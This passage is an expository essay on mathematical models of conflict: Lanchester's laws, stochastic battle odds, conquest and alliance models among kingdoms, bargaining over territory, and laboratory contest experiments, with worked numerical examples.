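The square law also implies that dividing a force weakens it. Suppose a force of 1,000 fights four groups of 400, one after another, and all are of equal quality. Destroying each group reduces the square of the first force's size by 400², or 160,000.

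| Battle | Force of 1,000 before | Force of 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| First group of 400 | 1,000 | 917 |
| Second group | 917 | 825 |
| Third group | 825 | 721 |
| Fourth group | 721 | 600 |

The single force ends with 600 units and its rivals with none, although they outnumber it 1.6 to 1. Military writers call this defeat in detail. If the four groups pool their forces, their 1,600 units win and √(1,600² - 1,000²), or about 1,249, survive.

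MacKay derives the rule that fighting in N equal parts, one after another, divides a side's fighting strength by N. In this example the 1,600 could still win if they fought in two halves, with about 529 of the second half left, but not if they fought in three equal parts.

The groups can pool their strength without gathering in one place. If all four attack at once and the force of 1,000 has to send 250 against each, every group wins its own battle with about 312 left, for the same total of 1,249. The groups lose only when their opponent can concentrate on one of them while the others wait. For many small actors facing a large one, the timing of their resistance may therefore matter more than whether they merge.

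Dividing the larger force can also let quality beat numbers. In the earlier example, 2,000 ordinary units beat 1,000 that were three times as effective. If the better force can fight the 2,000 as two separate groups of 1,000, one after the other, it wins both battles and has 577 units left.

Under the linear law, the groups lose nothing by fighting separately. The force of 1,000 destroys the first two groups and has 200 units left. The third group destroys those 200 and keeps 200 of its own. With the untouched fourth group, the rivals have 600 units left, as many as if they had pooled. Whether dispersed actors need to coordinate therefore depends on whether their opponent can concentrate its attack on one of them.

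### Retreat, terrain and reinforcement

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the square law: the units are exposed to one another, each can target the enemy directly, and neither side receives reinforcements. The law also assumes that both sides fight to the end. These assumptions are much of the reason its result is so severe.

Retreat is the simplest way for the weaker side to survive. If the force of 1,000 withdraws after losing 300 units, it keeps 70% of its strength and its opponent has 837 units left. The ratio of the larger force to the smaller has grown only from 1.1 to 1.2. Reinforcement can reverse the outcome. If 200 fresh units join the smaller force when it is down to 500 and the larger one is down to 678, the smaller side has 700 and wins with about 173 left.

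Terrain can change which law applies. MacKay gives the example of tanks dispersed and hidden at the edge of a wood. The enemy has to fire into the whole area, and its fire becomes less effective as that area grows. According to ScienceBlog, RAND expects AI to make such hiding more systematic by coordinating decoys and false radio traffic. A weaker side that can hide may therefore avoid a battle in which the enemy's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers.

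Crowding can protect a small, very capable force even under aimed fire. MacKay describes a few superior units surrounded by opponents, most of whom cannot bring their weapons to bear. Suppose 100 units are each 100 times as effective as any of 2,000 opponents. Under the square law, the 2,000 win, with a strength of 4 million against 1 million. But if only as many of the 2,000 can fire effectively as there are superior units, about 164 of them are left when the superior force has lost half its number. The remaining 50 superior units would then win even under the square law.

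### From certainty to odds

Lanchester's equations also leave out chance. Hirshleifer observed that, once the forces are adjusted for effectiveness, the equations are the limit of the ratio form as m grows without bound. At m = 100, a 10% lead gives odds of about 14,000 to 1. In the limit, any lead makes victory certain, so a side's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 as it overtakes the other.

The "square" in the square law means something different from m = 2. At m = 2, a side with a 10% lead still loses 45% of the time, while under either of Lanchester's laws, square or linear, it never loses. The exponent in each law determines how much quality it takes to offset smaller numbers and how many of the winning side survive.

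Random versions of the equations make the outcome uncertain again. *Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (Hankin 2024) examines a model in which two fleets lose ships one at a time, and a fleet's chance of suffering the next loss equals the enemy's share of the ships still afloat. A fleet of two facing a single ship has a one-in-three chance of losing the first ship. That loss would make the fight even, so the larger fleet loses one time in six and wins 83% of the time. Five ships beat four 71.5% of the time, and nine beat eight 66% of the time.

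Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, give a formula for larger forces. With equal quality under the square law, the chance that A beats B is approximately Φ(θ), where

θ = (√3/2) × (A² - B²) / √(A³ + B³)

and Φ(θ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below θ. For 12 units against 10, the formula gives 77%, and the exact answer is 76.8%. Under the linear law, θ is (A - B)/√(A + B). The next table applies both versions to a 10% lead and shows the m that would give the same odds in the ratio form.

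| Forces | Chance for the larger side, square law | Equivalent m | Chance for the larger side, linear law | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 65% | 6 | 59% | 4 |
| 110 against 100 | 88% | 21 | 75% | 12 |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 99.99% | 99 | 98.5% | 44 |

The edge is the same in every row, but decisiveness grows with the size of the forces. The effect of luck also grows, but more slowly than the gap between the sides, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across many units. For a very small edge, making both sides ten times larger multiplies m by about 3.2, compared with ten in the difference form. So in attrition between many independent units, rivals who match a leader's percentage growth still see their chances fall, but more slowly than the difference form implies.

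ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm in the RAND example wins "every time", but Kearney and Martin's formula, which allows for chance, gives the 950 drones about a 93% chance of winning. In Lanchester's equations, two equal forces of 1,000 wear each other down to nothing. In the random version, one side eventually gets ahead by luck and wins with about 187 units left on average.

Hankin also examines fleets that surrender as soon as they are two ships behind. Nine ships then beat eight 76% of the time, compared with 66% in a fight to the finish, because the smaller fleet gives up its chance to recover. But if it falls behind early, it surrenders with most of its ships afloat, so the rule also makes the loser more likely to survive.

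All these odds assume that each unit's luck is independent. Bad weather or a code the enemy has broken can affect a whole army at once, and adding soldiers does not average out that kind of luck. Copies of one AI system may share flaws, so an attack that disables one could disable them all. A million copies could then behave more like a handful of independent units, and the result would be much less certain than if each copy's luck were independent.

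## Repeated conflict: conquest, accumulated wins and alliances

Luck averages out over many battles much as it does over many soldiers. At m = 2, an actor with an 11% lead wins a single battle about 55% of the time. If it fights the same rival 101 times and the prize goes to whoever wins more battles, it takes the prize about 84% of the time. It would have that chance in a single battle only if m were about 17.

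| Battles in the series | Chance of winning the series at 51% per battle | Chance at 55% per battle | Single-battle m that matches the 55% column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 2 |
| 7 | 52% | 61% | 4 |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 17 |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% | 72 |

A long series of battles can therefore be far from proportional even if each battle is nearly proportional. The figures assume that luck in one battle is independent of luck in the next, and that neither side's capability changes.

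### How the victory rule matters

Suppose a series of battles goes to the side that first leads by K battles, as in a tug-of-war. A side's odds of winning the series then equal its odds of winning one battle raised to the power K, so the rule multiplies m by K. With a 55% chance per battle and K = 10, the better side wins the series 88% of the time, after 76 battles on average. If a side has to win ten battles in a row instead, the better side wins 86% of the time, but the series lasts about 750 battles on average because every defeat resets the loser's run.

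Contestants also change their effort as the score changes. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two equal contestants who choose how hard to try in each battle. An early win, even a lucky one, makes the contest lopsided. The trailing contestant has less to gain from the next battle and tries less, so the leader can win with little effort. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

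In a best-of-three series for a prize of 100, with m = 1 in each battle, both sides put 25 into the last battle if the score reaches one win each, and each expects a net gain of 25 from it. In the second battle, the winner of the first is therefore fighting for an extra 75, and its rival for an extra 25. The leader puts in about 14 and its rival about 5, so the leader wins the second battle 75% of the time and the series 87.5% of the time. If both sides tried equally hard throughout, the leader would win the series only 75% of the time.

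Deng and colleagues show that some discouragement always remains when the order of wins and losses doesn't affect the result. In a tug-of-war with a very large K, the leader becomes almost certain to win each further battle as its lead grows, even with many battles still to go. When victory requires a long run of consecutive wins, the side that is behind can always get back into contention, so both keep trying, and their total effort can come close to the full value of the prize. Because the contestants start out equal, these results describe how luck creates a leader and don't measure the value of a lead in capability. They suggest that a rivalry stays open longer when something regularly wipes out past wins, though the rivals spend a great deal of effort as a result.

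### Kingdoms that absorb each other

A win in a series of this kind improves only the winner's score, while conquest also adds to its capability. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models kingdoms, each with its own ruler and resources, joined by a network that determines who can attack whom. In each round, a ruler chosen at random moves first and can either stay at peace or attack one or more neighbours in sequence, committing all its resources to each fight. The winner takes the loser's resources, land and borders, which may bring new neighbours within reach, and the loser is out of the game. If the ruler chooses peace, another may attack. The game ends when everyone chooses peace or only one ruler is left, so it tests survival and stability directly.

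Rulers in this model want to maximise their expected resources. If the richer of two rulers has xA, the poorer has xB, and the richer wins with probability p, fighting is worthwhile for the richer one when

(xA + xB)p > xA

A contest is rich-rewarding if fighting always raises the richer side's expected holdings, and poor-rewarding if it always raises the poorer side's. If one side has 60 units and the other has 40, the richer side wins 69% of the time at m = 2, so its expected holdings rise to 69 and the poorer side's fall to 31. At m = 0.5, the richer side wins 55% of the time, so its expected holdings fall to 55 and the poorer side's rise to 45.

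Dividing both sides of the inequality by xA + xB gives p > xA/(xA + xB). A contest is therefore rich-rewarding when the leader's chance of winning exceeds its share of capability, so that the proportionality condition fails in the leader's favour. In the ratio form, this happens whenever m is above 1. At m = 1, fighting does not change expected holdings.

Under the difference form, war can favor either the richer or the poorer kingdom, depending on how large the kingdoms are. With k = 0.04, the dividing line is a kingdom size of 25 units. A kingdom with 12 units that fights one with 8 can expect to end up with 10.8, so the richer side loses units on average. A kingdom with 60 that fights one with 40 can expect to end up with 69. The ratio is the same in both cases, so growth alone can change whether the richer kingdom should avoid war or seek it.

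An attack that raises expected holdings can still be very risky. At m = 2, a side with 60 units attacking one with 40 gains 9 on average but loses everything 31% of the time. Dziubiński and colleagues note that aversion to risk acts like an extra cost of war. If a ruler valued resources by their square root, so that 100 units were worth only twice as much as 25, the same attack would be worthwhile only when m was above 3. A cautious actor with a small edge therefore has much less reason to attack than the basic test implies.

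### Why every ruler attacks when m is above 1

Under a rich-rewarding contest, waiting is dangerous because rivals may absorb each other. Suppose a ruler with 40 units has two neighbours with 30 each. At m = 2, attacking them one after the other succeeds 54% of the time. If one neighbour absorbs the other first, the ruler faces 60 units and wins 31% of the time, because when m is above 1 a merged kingdom has more weight in the contest than its two parts had separately. At m = 0.5 waiting is better, since attacking in sequence succeeds 32% of the time and fighting the merged neighbour succeeds 45% of the time.

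A ruler who attacks in sequence at m above 1 should also start with the weakest opponent, if all are within reach. At m = 2, a ruler with 40 units who faces opponents with 20 and 35 wins both fights 60% of the time by starting with the weaker opponent and 53% of the time by starting with the stronger. The network can change the best order, because a strong neighbour sometimes blocks the way to a weaker kingdom worth reaching early.

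The main theorem in *The Strategy of Conquest* builds on this. A ruler is called strong if there is an order in which they could fight all their opponents and be richer than each one at the time, counting the resources won in earlier fights. The richest ruler is always strong. If everyone else stays peaceful, each fight in that order raises the strong ruler's expected holdings, so the ruler gains by fighting on until no opponents are left.

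Other rulers may not stay peaceful, which gives the strong ruler even more reason to attack. Any delay gives rivals time to merge into larger opponents or to attack first. So when three or more rulers are left, the strong ruler's best choice is to attack all the others in sequence, whatever they do.

The remaining rulers can predict this. Suppose that three neighbours have 40, 35 and 25 units, with m = 2. If the poorest attacks the middle one and then the richest, it ends up with everything 23% of the time, so its expected holdings fall from 25 to 23. If it waits until the other two have merged, it faces 75 units and wins 10% of the time, so its expected holdings fall to 10. Every ruler therefore attacks a neighbour as soon as possible, including those who expect to lose. When two are left, the richer one attacks. As long as the network connects all the kingdoms, directly or through others,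 one ruler ends up with all of them.

That ruler need not be the one who started with the most. Suppose that ten kingdoms all border each other, one has 11 units, the others have slightly different amounts close to 10, and m is extremely high. Nine of the ten rulers are strong, because even the second poorest can conquer the poorest and then have more than anyone else. According to Dziubiński and colleagues, each strong ruler then has at least a one-in-ten chance of taking everything. The leader's chance is therefore between 10% and 20%, so although one ruler is certain to dominate, a 10% lead does little to decide which.

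This depends on letting one ruler complete a campaign while the others wait. In a variant where each ruler can attack only one opponent before the next draw, Dziubiński and colleagues find that the richest ruler does much better in their examples at m = 8. They also computed the outcome for 200,000 random cases with ten kingdoms, at least two strong rulers and m between 2 and 32. In every case the fighting continued until one ruler remained.

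A ruler's strength depends on the kingdom's position as well as its wealth. A fairly rich ruler can be weak if the neighbours are richer, and a poorer ruler can be strong if there are easy targets nearby. In one set of ten unequal kingdoms, two rulers are weak when every kingdom borders every other, and four are weak when there are only nine shared borders. More borders give more rulers a chance of final victory, but they don't help more than one ruler survive.

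### When fighting favours the poorer side

When m is below 1, a poorer ruler gains on average by fighting a richer one, but gains more by letting others fight first and then attacking the larger kingdom that results. Peace becomes possible because everyone wants someone else to start.

Three neighbouring rulers each hold about 10 units, and m = 0.5. If one attacks another and wins, it will hold 20 units, and the third, as the poorer side, will then attack it. The first attacker therefore has to win twice to keep anything. Its chance of doing so is 29%, so attacking lowers its expected holdings from 10 units to 8.8. Nobody attacks, and all three survive, because they expect the first war to lead to another.

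Inequality can break this peace. If one of the three rulers has more than about 17 units while the others still have 10, attacking the richest becomes worthwhile for a poorer ruler, even though a second war will follow. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that in any connected network, whatever resources the other kingdoms have, a ruler who is rich enough becomes worth attacking, and the war continues until one ruler is left. An attack can be worthwhile even at poor odds. At m = 0.5, a ruler with 1 unit who attacks one with 100 loses 91% of the time, but its expected holdings rise from 1 to about 9.

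The low m that Hirshleifer requires for anarchy to last therefore does not guarantee survival here. When m is close to zero, all rulers have nearly equal expected holdings, but that can still be true of a lottery in which one of them gets everything. In calculations with ten kingdoms, peace was more common when starting resources were more similar, at both m = 0.05 and m = 0.8. This is encouraging for comparable actors, as long as m is below 1. Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear empirical evidence on which kind of contest describes actual wars.

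### Alliances

In the basic model, each kingdom defends itself alone. Dziubiński and colleagues then let the other kingdoms form a defensive alliance once they know which ruler may attack. The alliance uses its combined resources to protect any member. If any kingdom can join and m is high, one ruler conquers the rest only if they start with more than half of all resources. The leader with 11 units, facing nine rivals with about 10 each, cannot safely attack any of them, because two rivals together have nearly twice as much as the leader.

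An alliance can fail if the attacker's territory separates its members and they can't cross it to help each other. Suppose nine kingdoms lie in a row, and the middle one has 5 units of resources while each of the others has 1. The middle kingdom has only 38% of the total, but it separates its opponents into two groups with 4 units each and can conquer both. When m is high, peace among three or more rulers is guaranteed if every neighbour of every ruler belongs to a possible alliance with more resources than that ruler has.

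These results make the strong assumptions that allies keep their promises and can pool everything they have. A ruler may prefer to leave defence to others, and the model doesn't test whether allies would turn on each other once the threat has passed. Still, alliances address the danger of a very decisive contest more directly than spreading capability more evenly does, because a leader facing an alliance needs to be richer than the whole group rather than just its next opponent.

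### Losses in war and buffer states

If every war also destroys a fraction of the rulers' combined resources, the winner gains less. When more than half is destroyed, no attack by a richer ruler is worthwhile, whatever the value of m. A much smaller loss can be enough for peace. At m = 2, losing about 17% makes every attack unprofitable on average.

With moderate losses and a higher m, a richer ruler attacks only opponents of intermediate size. At m = 16, with 20% of resources lost, a ruler with 10 units gains from a single war against an opponent with between 2.5 and about 9.7 units. A smaller opponent has too little to make up for the losses, and a larger one is too likely to win. The rival here is therefore safe from a ruler with a 3% lead but not from one with a 10% lead.

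A small kingdom can then act as a buffer between two large ones, but only if it is poor and provides the only route between them. In an example from *The Strategy of Conquest* with the same m and losses, a third kingdom separates two with 10 and 9 units. If the middle kingdom has less than 1.79 units, neither large ruler finds it worth conquering, even as a route to the other, and all three survive. If it has more, one of the large rulers attacks. If the two large kingdoms share a border, the richer attacks the other directly.

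Higher losses from war can sometimes make an attack more likely. When m is below 1, rulers may refrain from a first war because they expect more wars to follow. If higher losses make those later wars unlikely, a ruler may no longer fear escalation and may attack.

### Takeover without war

In the main version of the conquest model, the loser of a war disappears at once. Real states often take territory one province at a time, and they can do it by threats. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide a territory in each period. State 1 demands a division, and State 2 either accepts it or fights a costly war that eliminates one of them. The odds in that war depend on how much territory each state held in the previous period, so every concession weakens State 2 in the next round of bargaining.

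No war occurs in this model if the territory can be divided finely enough and the military odds change smoothly with it. State 1 demands just enough to leave State 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting. The final division depends on how strongly additional territory affects the odds. Fearon calls a strong effect offence dominance and compares it to high decisiveness in Hirshleifer's models. In that case, the weaker state ends up with nothing or almost nothing. If the effect is weak, concessions lead to a stable division from almost any starting point.

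An example using the ratio form shows how quickly State 1 can gain territory. Suppose that m is 2, each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, and war would cost State 2 half of what the whole territory yields in one period. If State 1 starts with 55% of the territory, it has 62% after ten periods, 77% after twenty and all of it after 26. No single concession is large enough to make war worthwhile for State 2. At m = 0.5, the same process stops when State 1 has about 60%. That division is uneven only because State 1 makes all the demands and war would be costly for State 2.

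Peace therefore does not prove that power is balanced, since a state can disappear through concessions that it prefers to fighting. War can still occur if losing a small piece of land would suddenly change the odds. For example, if a river protects State 2, giving up the far bank might be so dangerous that State 2 fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

Gradual change does not always protect the weaker side at low m, either. In a 2019 revision of their paper, Dziubiński and colleagues let rulers capture parts of a kingdom through repeated wars. One ruler ends up with everything under both rich-rewarding and poor-rewarding contests, because each gain makes a ruler safer from complete defeat and gives it more reason to keep fighting. Fearon's states transfer territory by agreement, which at low m moves them towards a stable division, whereas these rulers gain territory by winning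 fights, and chance affects each step.

The many-country models in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) and *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) also lead to a single dominant power, according to Dziubiński and colleagues, but they assume that geography does not limit who can fight whom. Krainin and Wiseman model bargaining among any number of countries whose military strength varies randomly over time. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, by contrast, a kingdom's strength changes only when it wins or loses a war. Hegemony therefore doesn't depend on a restrictive map or on fixed strengths, though the models all assume that countries can use force against each other without an outside authority to stop them.

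### Concentration in large groups

Power can also become concentrated even when nobody takes it from anyone else. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models families that compete each period for a new prize, such as public funds. Each generation inherits what remains of its family's power after some has worn away, then decides how much to add. Adding power quickly takes disproportionately more resources than adding it slowly. One family wins each prize according to the difference form, and the losers keep their power for the next contest.

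The difference form makes an additional unit of power most useful to an actor who is closely matched with all its opponents combined. Two equal rivals therefore push each other to accumulate more, up to a maximum level. If one starts well ahead, each side gains less from another unit, but the weaker one may stop investing while the leader continues. Here the discouragement effect works through investment between contests. In the long run, power is either shared equally by everyone, shared equally by a small group of oligarchs, or held by one dictator.

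Equality becomes unstable when the group is large enough. When N actors have equal power, one more unit raises an actor's chance of winning by

k(N - 1)/N²

With k = 0.04, this is 1 percentage point for two actors, 0.36 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. An actor in a large group faces so many equally powerful opponents that a little more power hardly changes its chances. If maintaining a unit costs 0.2% of the prize, equality at the maximum level can last among up to 18 actors, but with 19, everyone has a reason to let some power wear away.

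Dictatorship doesn't have this problem, because the many powerless actors, who each have a tiny chance of winning, together give the dictator a reason to remain strong. If the maximum level of power is high enough and the maintenance cost is the same, a dictator keeps enough power to win about 95% of the prizes, however large the group is. Each powerless actor gains so little from a first unit of power that it may not buy any. Papazyan presents this as an explanation for Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the early twentieth-century claim that large organisations inevitably come under the control of a few people.

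A more decisive contest makes equality less robust in the conquest model but more robust in this one. Doubling k from 0.04 to 0.08 raises the largest stable group of equals from 18 to 38, because each actor has more reason to keep up and a defeated actor loses only the current prize. In the conquest model a defeated actor loses everything, so a higher m gives the strong a reason to attack and the weak a reason to attack first.

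The result also assumes that actors care mainly about the present. Papazyan finds that if actors are very patient, equality at the maximum level is the only stable outcome, because the benefits of catching up last indefinitely while the cost is temporary. For companies or governments that plan decades ahead, the danger from large numbers may therefore be smaller than the main result implies, provided they can afford to keep investing while they are behind.

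## Laboratory experiments with unequal contestants

The models so far assume that actors work out exactly how much effort is worth making. Economists have tested this by having volunteers play the same contests for money. The experimenter sets both m and each player's resources, so if two groups play under rules that differ only in m, a systematic difference in their behaviour must come from m. Historical wars don't allow this comparison because, as Abbink points out in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, no two wars differ in only one respect.

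An experiment can't show how decisive real rivalries are, however, since the experimenter chose the value of m. The players are usually students risking part of a modest payment rather than their survival. Laboratory results are therefore much better evidence about how people react to a given m than about what governments or companies would do.

### The paradox of power with real players

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 participants. Each player in a pair divided an endowment between production and fighting, and the ratio form then determined each player's share of the pair's total output. According to Abbink, the twelve treatments varied the endowments (from equal to very unequal), the decisiveness (m = 1 or m = 4) and the pairing (fixed or changing partners).

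Theory predicts that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could earn more by changing only their own choice. The table shows this prediction for two illustrative ways of dividing 100 units, using the simple version of Hirshleifer's model in which the two outputs are added together.

| Resources | Decisiveness m | Predicted incomes | Poorer player's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
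| 60 and 40 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 50% |
| 60 and 40 | 4 | 10 and 10 | 50% |
| 80 and 20 | 1 | 31 and 25 | 45% |
| 80 and 20 | 4 | 42 and 8 | 15% |

At m = 1, the poorer player should gain on the richer one however unequal they are. At m = 4, the two should end up equal if the edge is 1.5 or less, and the poorer player should still narrow the gap if the edge is below about 2.2. With an edge of 4, as in the last row, the richer player should pull further ahead.

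Players broadly followed this pattern. Abbink's summary reports that the paradox held or failed in each treatment as predicted. Players also fought harder at m = 4 than at m = 1. Poorer players therefore gained on richer ones when decisiveness was low, but not when decisiveness was high and resources were unequal enough. However, Abbink counts the paradox as failing even if the rich merely stay rich, so his summary is stronger evidence that the poor stopped catching up than that the gap widened.

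The amounts fitted the theory less well than the pattern did, because players generally fought less than predicted. Poorer players in particular held something back when the theory predicted they would put everything into fighting. Abbink notes that any mistake there could only lower their effort, since they had nothing more to commit. Holding back reduces their income more when m is high. If the player with 20 units in the table puts only 15 into fighting and the richer player does not adjust, the poorer player's income falls from 25 to 23 at m = 1, but from about 8 to 3 at m = 4.

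Some of the restraint seems to have been deliberate. Durham and colleagues found that play was further from the equilibrium when partners stayed together, and further in the sixteenth round than over the session as a whole. Players' deviations also tended to go in the same direction. The researchers interpret this as learning to cooperate, although uncooperative play still dominated. If both players cut their fighting by the same proportion, both earn more, which helps them survive, and the balance between them doesn't change because their shares stay the same.

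Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repetition had a stronger effect in a related game. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after substantial early conflict, and players had to send costly signals before they reached peace. Rivals who expect to meet again may therefore waste less than the one-round theory predicts.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of small leads. Durham and colleagues used values of m no higher than 4, so they did not test the prediction that a 10% lead brings no advantage until m passes 20, although their results support the theory behind it.

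### Attack and defence

When only one side has something to lose, a small change in the effectiveness of attack can end peace. Abbink describes an experiment by Carter and Anderton in which one player, the defender, first divides resources between production and fortification. The other player sees this choice, then divides resources between production and attack. Only the defender's output is at risk, and the defender keeps a share f/(f + θa) of it, where f is fortification, a is attack and θ is the effectiveness of attack.

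Theory predicts no attack when θ is low, because a small defense is enough to make even the first unit of attack unprofitable. As θ rises, deterrence takes more defense, until the defender does better by fortifying less and accepting some losses. The attacker then goes from putting nothing into attack to putting in everything.

Suppose that the defender has 100 units, the attacker has 10, and each unit of production yields one unit of output. The switch then comes when θ is about two thirds. Just below that point, the defender spends 40 on fortification, keeps 60, and the attacker produces 10 in peace. Just above it, the defender spends 20 on fortification and still ends up with about 60, but the attacker takes 20. A tiny improvement in the effectiveness of attack has doubled the weaker player's income, even though the contest itself has m = 1. (At still higher values of θ, theory predicts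 that both players will divide their resources between production and arms.)

Carter and Anderton tested one value of θ from each of the three ranges. Each pair played eight rounds together. More than half of all outcomes matched the prediction exactly, rising to over two thirds in the final rounds. Attackers chose the best response to the defender's choice 86% of the time. Defenders, who had to guess what the attacker would do, matched their choice to the attacker's 65% of the time. So people can find these equilibria with a little practice, including the abrupt change from peace to attack.

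### Spending too much to win

Contests over an outside prize produce the opposite error from the one that Durham and colleagues found. Abbink reports that players regularly and substantially overspend in such contests. In equilibrium, each of n equal players should spend

m(n - 1)/n²

of the prize, as long as this leaves them a profit. At m = 1, two players should each spend a quarter of the prize, and four players should each spend three sixteenths, or three quarters between them. If all four spend a third more than that, they use up the entire prize, and on average nobody gains from taking part.

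The formula also implies that players should spend more when m is higher. Abbink cites two studies that varied m, one by Millner and Pratt and one by Potters and colleagues, and in both, spending changed in the predicted direction. Players therefore respond to decisiveness roughly as they should, but their spending starts from too high a level.

One explanation is that people enjoy winning, or enjoy seeing a rival lose. A player who values winning itself at 40, on top of a prize of 100, competes as if the prize were 140. If both players feel this way and m = 1, each spends 35 instead of 25, and their average profit falls from 25 to 15.

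*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Sheremeta, Masters and Cason, 2012) compares a lottery contest, in which a player's chance of taking the whole prize is proportional to performance, with a proportional-prize contest, in which players divide the same prize in proportion to performance. The equilibrium is the same in both, but players made more effort in the lottery and earned less, with more unequal payoffs. This fits the idea that players value winning itself, apart from the prize, because a divided prize has no single winner.

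Whether the prize is all-or-nothing or divisible also affects how we interpret a contest success function. When players choose their effort, they waste more of the value of an all-or-nothing prize than of a divisible one. This waste adds a threat to survival beyond the risk of ending up with nothing.

In the ratio form, players who all overspend by the same proportion keep the same chances of winning. But if the poorer player runs out of money, overspending favours the richer one. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 at m = 1, and one has 100 units to spend while the other has 30. In equilibrium each spends 25 and has an even chance. If both try to spend 50% more, the richer player spends 37.5 but the poorer one can spend only 30, so the poorer player's chance falls to 44%.

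One likely reason players overspent here, but not when they fought over their own output, is that fighting over output also shrinks the prize, which makes it easier to see what players lose by fighting. Another is that a poor player whose best choice is to spend everything on fighting cannot overspend. Carter and Anderton, whose players could also choose to produce, did not find systematic overspending either. Overspending may therefore be typical of races for an outside prize and not of conflict in general.

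### When weaker players drop out

When weaker players get discouraged, the balance moves towards the leader. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) let people of different ability decide whether to enter a contest. In one version a single winner received a fixed prize, and in the other the entrants divided the same prize in proportion to their achievement. More people entered when the prize was proportional, and their total achievement was higher, because differences in ability discouraged weaker players less. Stronger entrants performed the same under both rules.

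The rule for dividing the prize can determine whether the weaker player enters. Suppose that entering costs 10, the prize is 100, and the stronger player will perform three times as well as the weaker one. A proportional rule gives the weaker player 25, so entering is worthwhile. If the best performer takes everything and luck gives the weaker player only a 5% chance of winning, entering brings in 5 on average, so the weaker player stays out and the stronger player gets the whole prize unopposed.

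To see how strong this effect should be when the edge is small, we can start with the extreme case in which m is infinite and the player who makes more effort always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the loser also pays. If both players made a predictable effort, the loser could do better by making none, or by making slightly more than the winner and taking the prize. In equilibrium, both therefore choose their effort at random, and the weaker player sometimes makes none. The next table compares the equilibrium of the all-pay auction with that of a contest at m = 1, when both players value the prize equally but the weaker player pays more per unit of effort.

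| How much more the weaker player pays per unit | Weaker player makes no effort, all-pay auction | Weaker player wins, all-pay auction | Weaker player wins, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 9% of the time | 45% | 48% |
| Twice as much | 50% of the time | 25% | 33% |
| Four times as much | 75% of the time | 13% | 20% |

A player who is 10% less efficient than their rival still wins 45% of the time, but would always lose if both had to commit a fixed budget. In theory, discouragement is therefore mild between nearly equal players and severe between very unequal ones. This supports the hope that comparable tools keep rivals in the contest. But this result depends on the stronger player wanting to save effort, and an actor who cares only about winning would commit everything.

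Sheremeta and colleagues also tested contests in which the best performer won outright, with some random noise added to performance. Effort was consistently higher in these contests than under the other rules. A winner-take-all prize can therefore draw more effort from those who take part while discouraging weaker people from entering, so high total effort is not evidence that a contest is balanced.

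### Advantages that carry over

Inequality grows much more when past wins make future wins more likely. *Ruling the roost* reports an experiment in which groups of six players competed repeatedly for "chickens". In one treatment, a system of patronage made winners more likely to win again. The other treatment had no patronage, and a win made later wins less likely.

| | Top-ranked player's share of chickens | Bottom-ranked player's share |
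|---|---|---|
| With patronage | almost half | 2% |
| Without patronage | 20% | 13% |

An equal division would have given each player about 17%. The top player got about one and a half times as much as the bottom player without patronage, and more than twenty times as much with it. The experiment tests both stability and proportionality, and it shows that rules that let wins accumulate can produce dominance within a single laboratory session. But the inequality and the vicious circle were both less extreme than the model predicted, so the players' own behaviour reduced the concentration.

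### Bargaining, groups and alliances

In some experiments, unequal players could agree on a division instead of fighting. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that the effect of inequality depended on who proposed the division. When a mediator proposed it, conflict was equally likely whether or not power was balanced. When the players made their own demands, conflict was more likely if power was unequal. Their demands reflected their strengths, but neither side could be sure what the other would ask for. An even split is the obvious division for equal players, but a player with 60% of the strength might reasonably ask for 55%, 60% or 70%. Comparable capabilities may therefore help prevent conflict by making agreement easier.

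Peace is less predictable when more than two players can attack each other at any time. Abbink describes an experiment by Powell and Wilson in which six players could invest in offence or defence, or keep their money. The winner of an attack took the loser's endowment. Groups ended with between 14% and 71% of what they could have earned. Some learned to cooperate, while others got worse over time. Smith and colleagues then let players band together and pool their offence or defence, but this did not significantly change efficiency, perhaps because there were too few sessions to detect a difference.

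Belonging to a group can also make people more willing to start a fight. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, let players choose between a safe alternative and a contest, which was one against one, two against two or two against one. The expected monetary gain from fighting was the same in every case, yet players chose conflict more often when they had a partner. An alliance that small actors form for protection might therefore make them more aggressive.

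Ke and colleagues varied group size but not the noise in the contest, so their results don't show whether alliances matter more when contests are decisive. In theory they should, because pooling helps small actors when m is above 1 and hurts them when it is below. Experimenters could test this directly by offering players the choice to pool at m = 2 and at m = 0.5 and seeing whether they pool only at m = 2.

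*Too Big to Prevail* (2021) examines coalitions that win a prize first and divide it later, so a strong member can demand more than originally agreed. Suppose that any two of three players can win a prize of 100, that their strengths are 5, 4 and 2, and that coalition members eventually divide the prize in proportion to strength. The weakest player gets 29 with the strongest and 33 with the middle one. The middle player gets 44 with the strongest and 67 with the weakest. These two therefore prefer to ally with each other, and the strongest player gets nothing. The experiment confirmed that strength can be a disadvantage when the division comes later. A strongest player who could make binding promises about the division would avoid this problem.

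## Records of battles and wars

Experimenters choose m for their players, but for armies we have to infer it from what happened. Daily records of long battles show how losses depended on troop numbers, so we can use them to test Lanchester's equations. Lists of battles and wars show how often the side with more capability won, which is a more direct test of proportionality.

### What the daily fits measure

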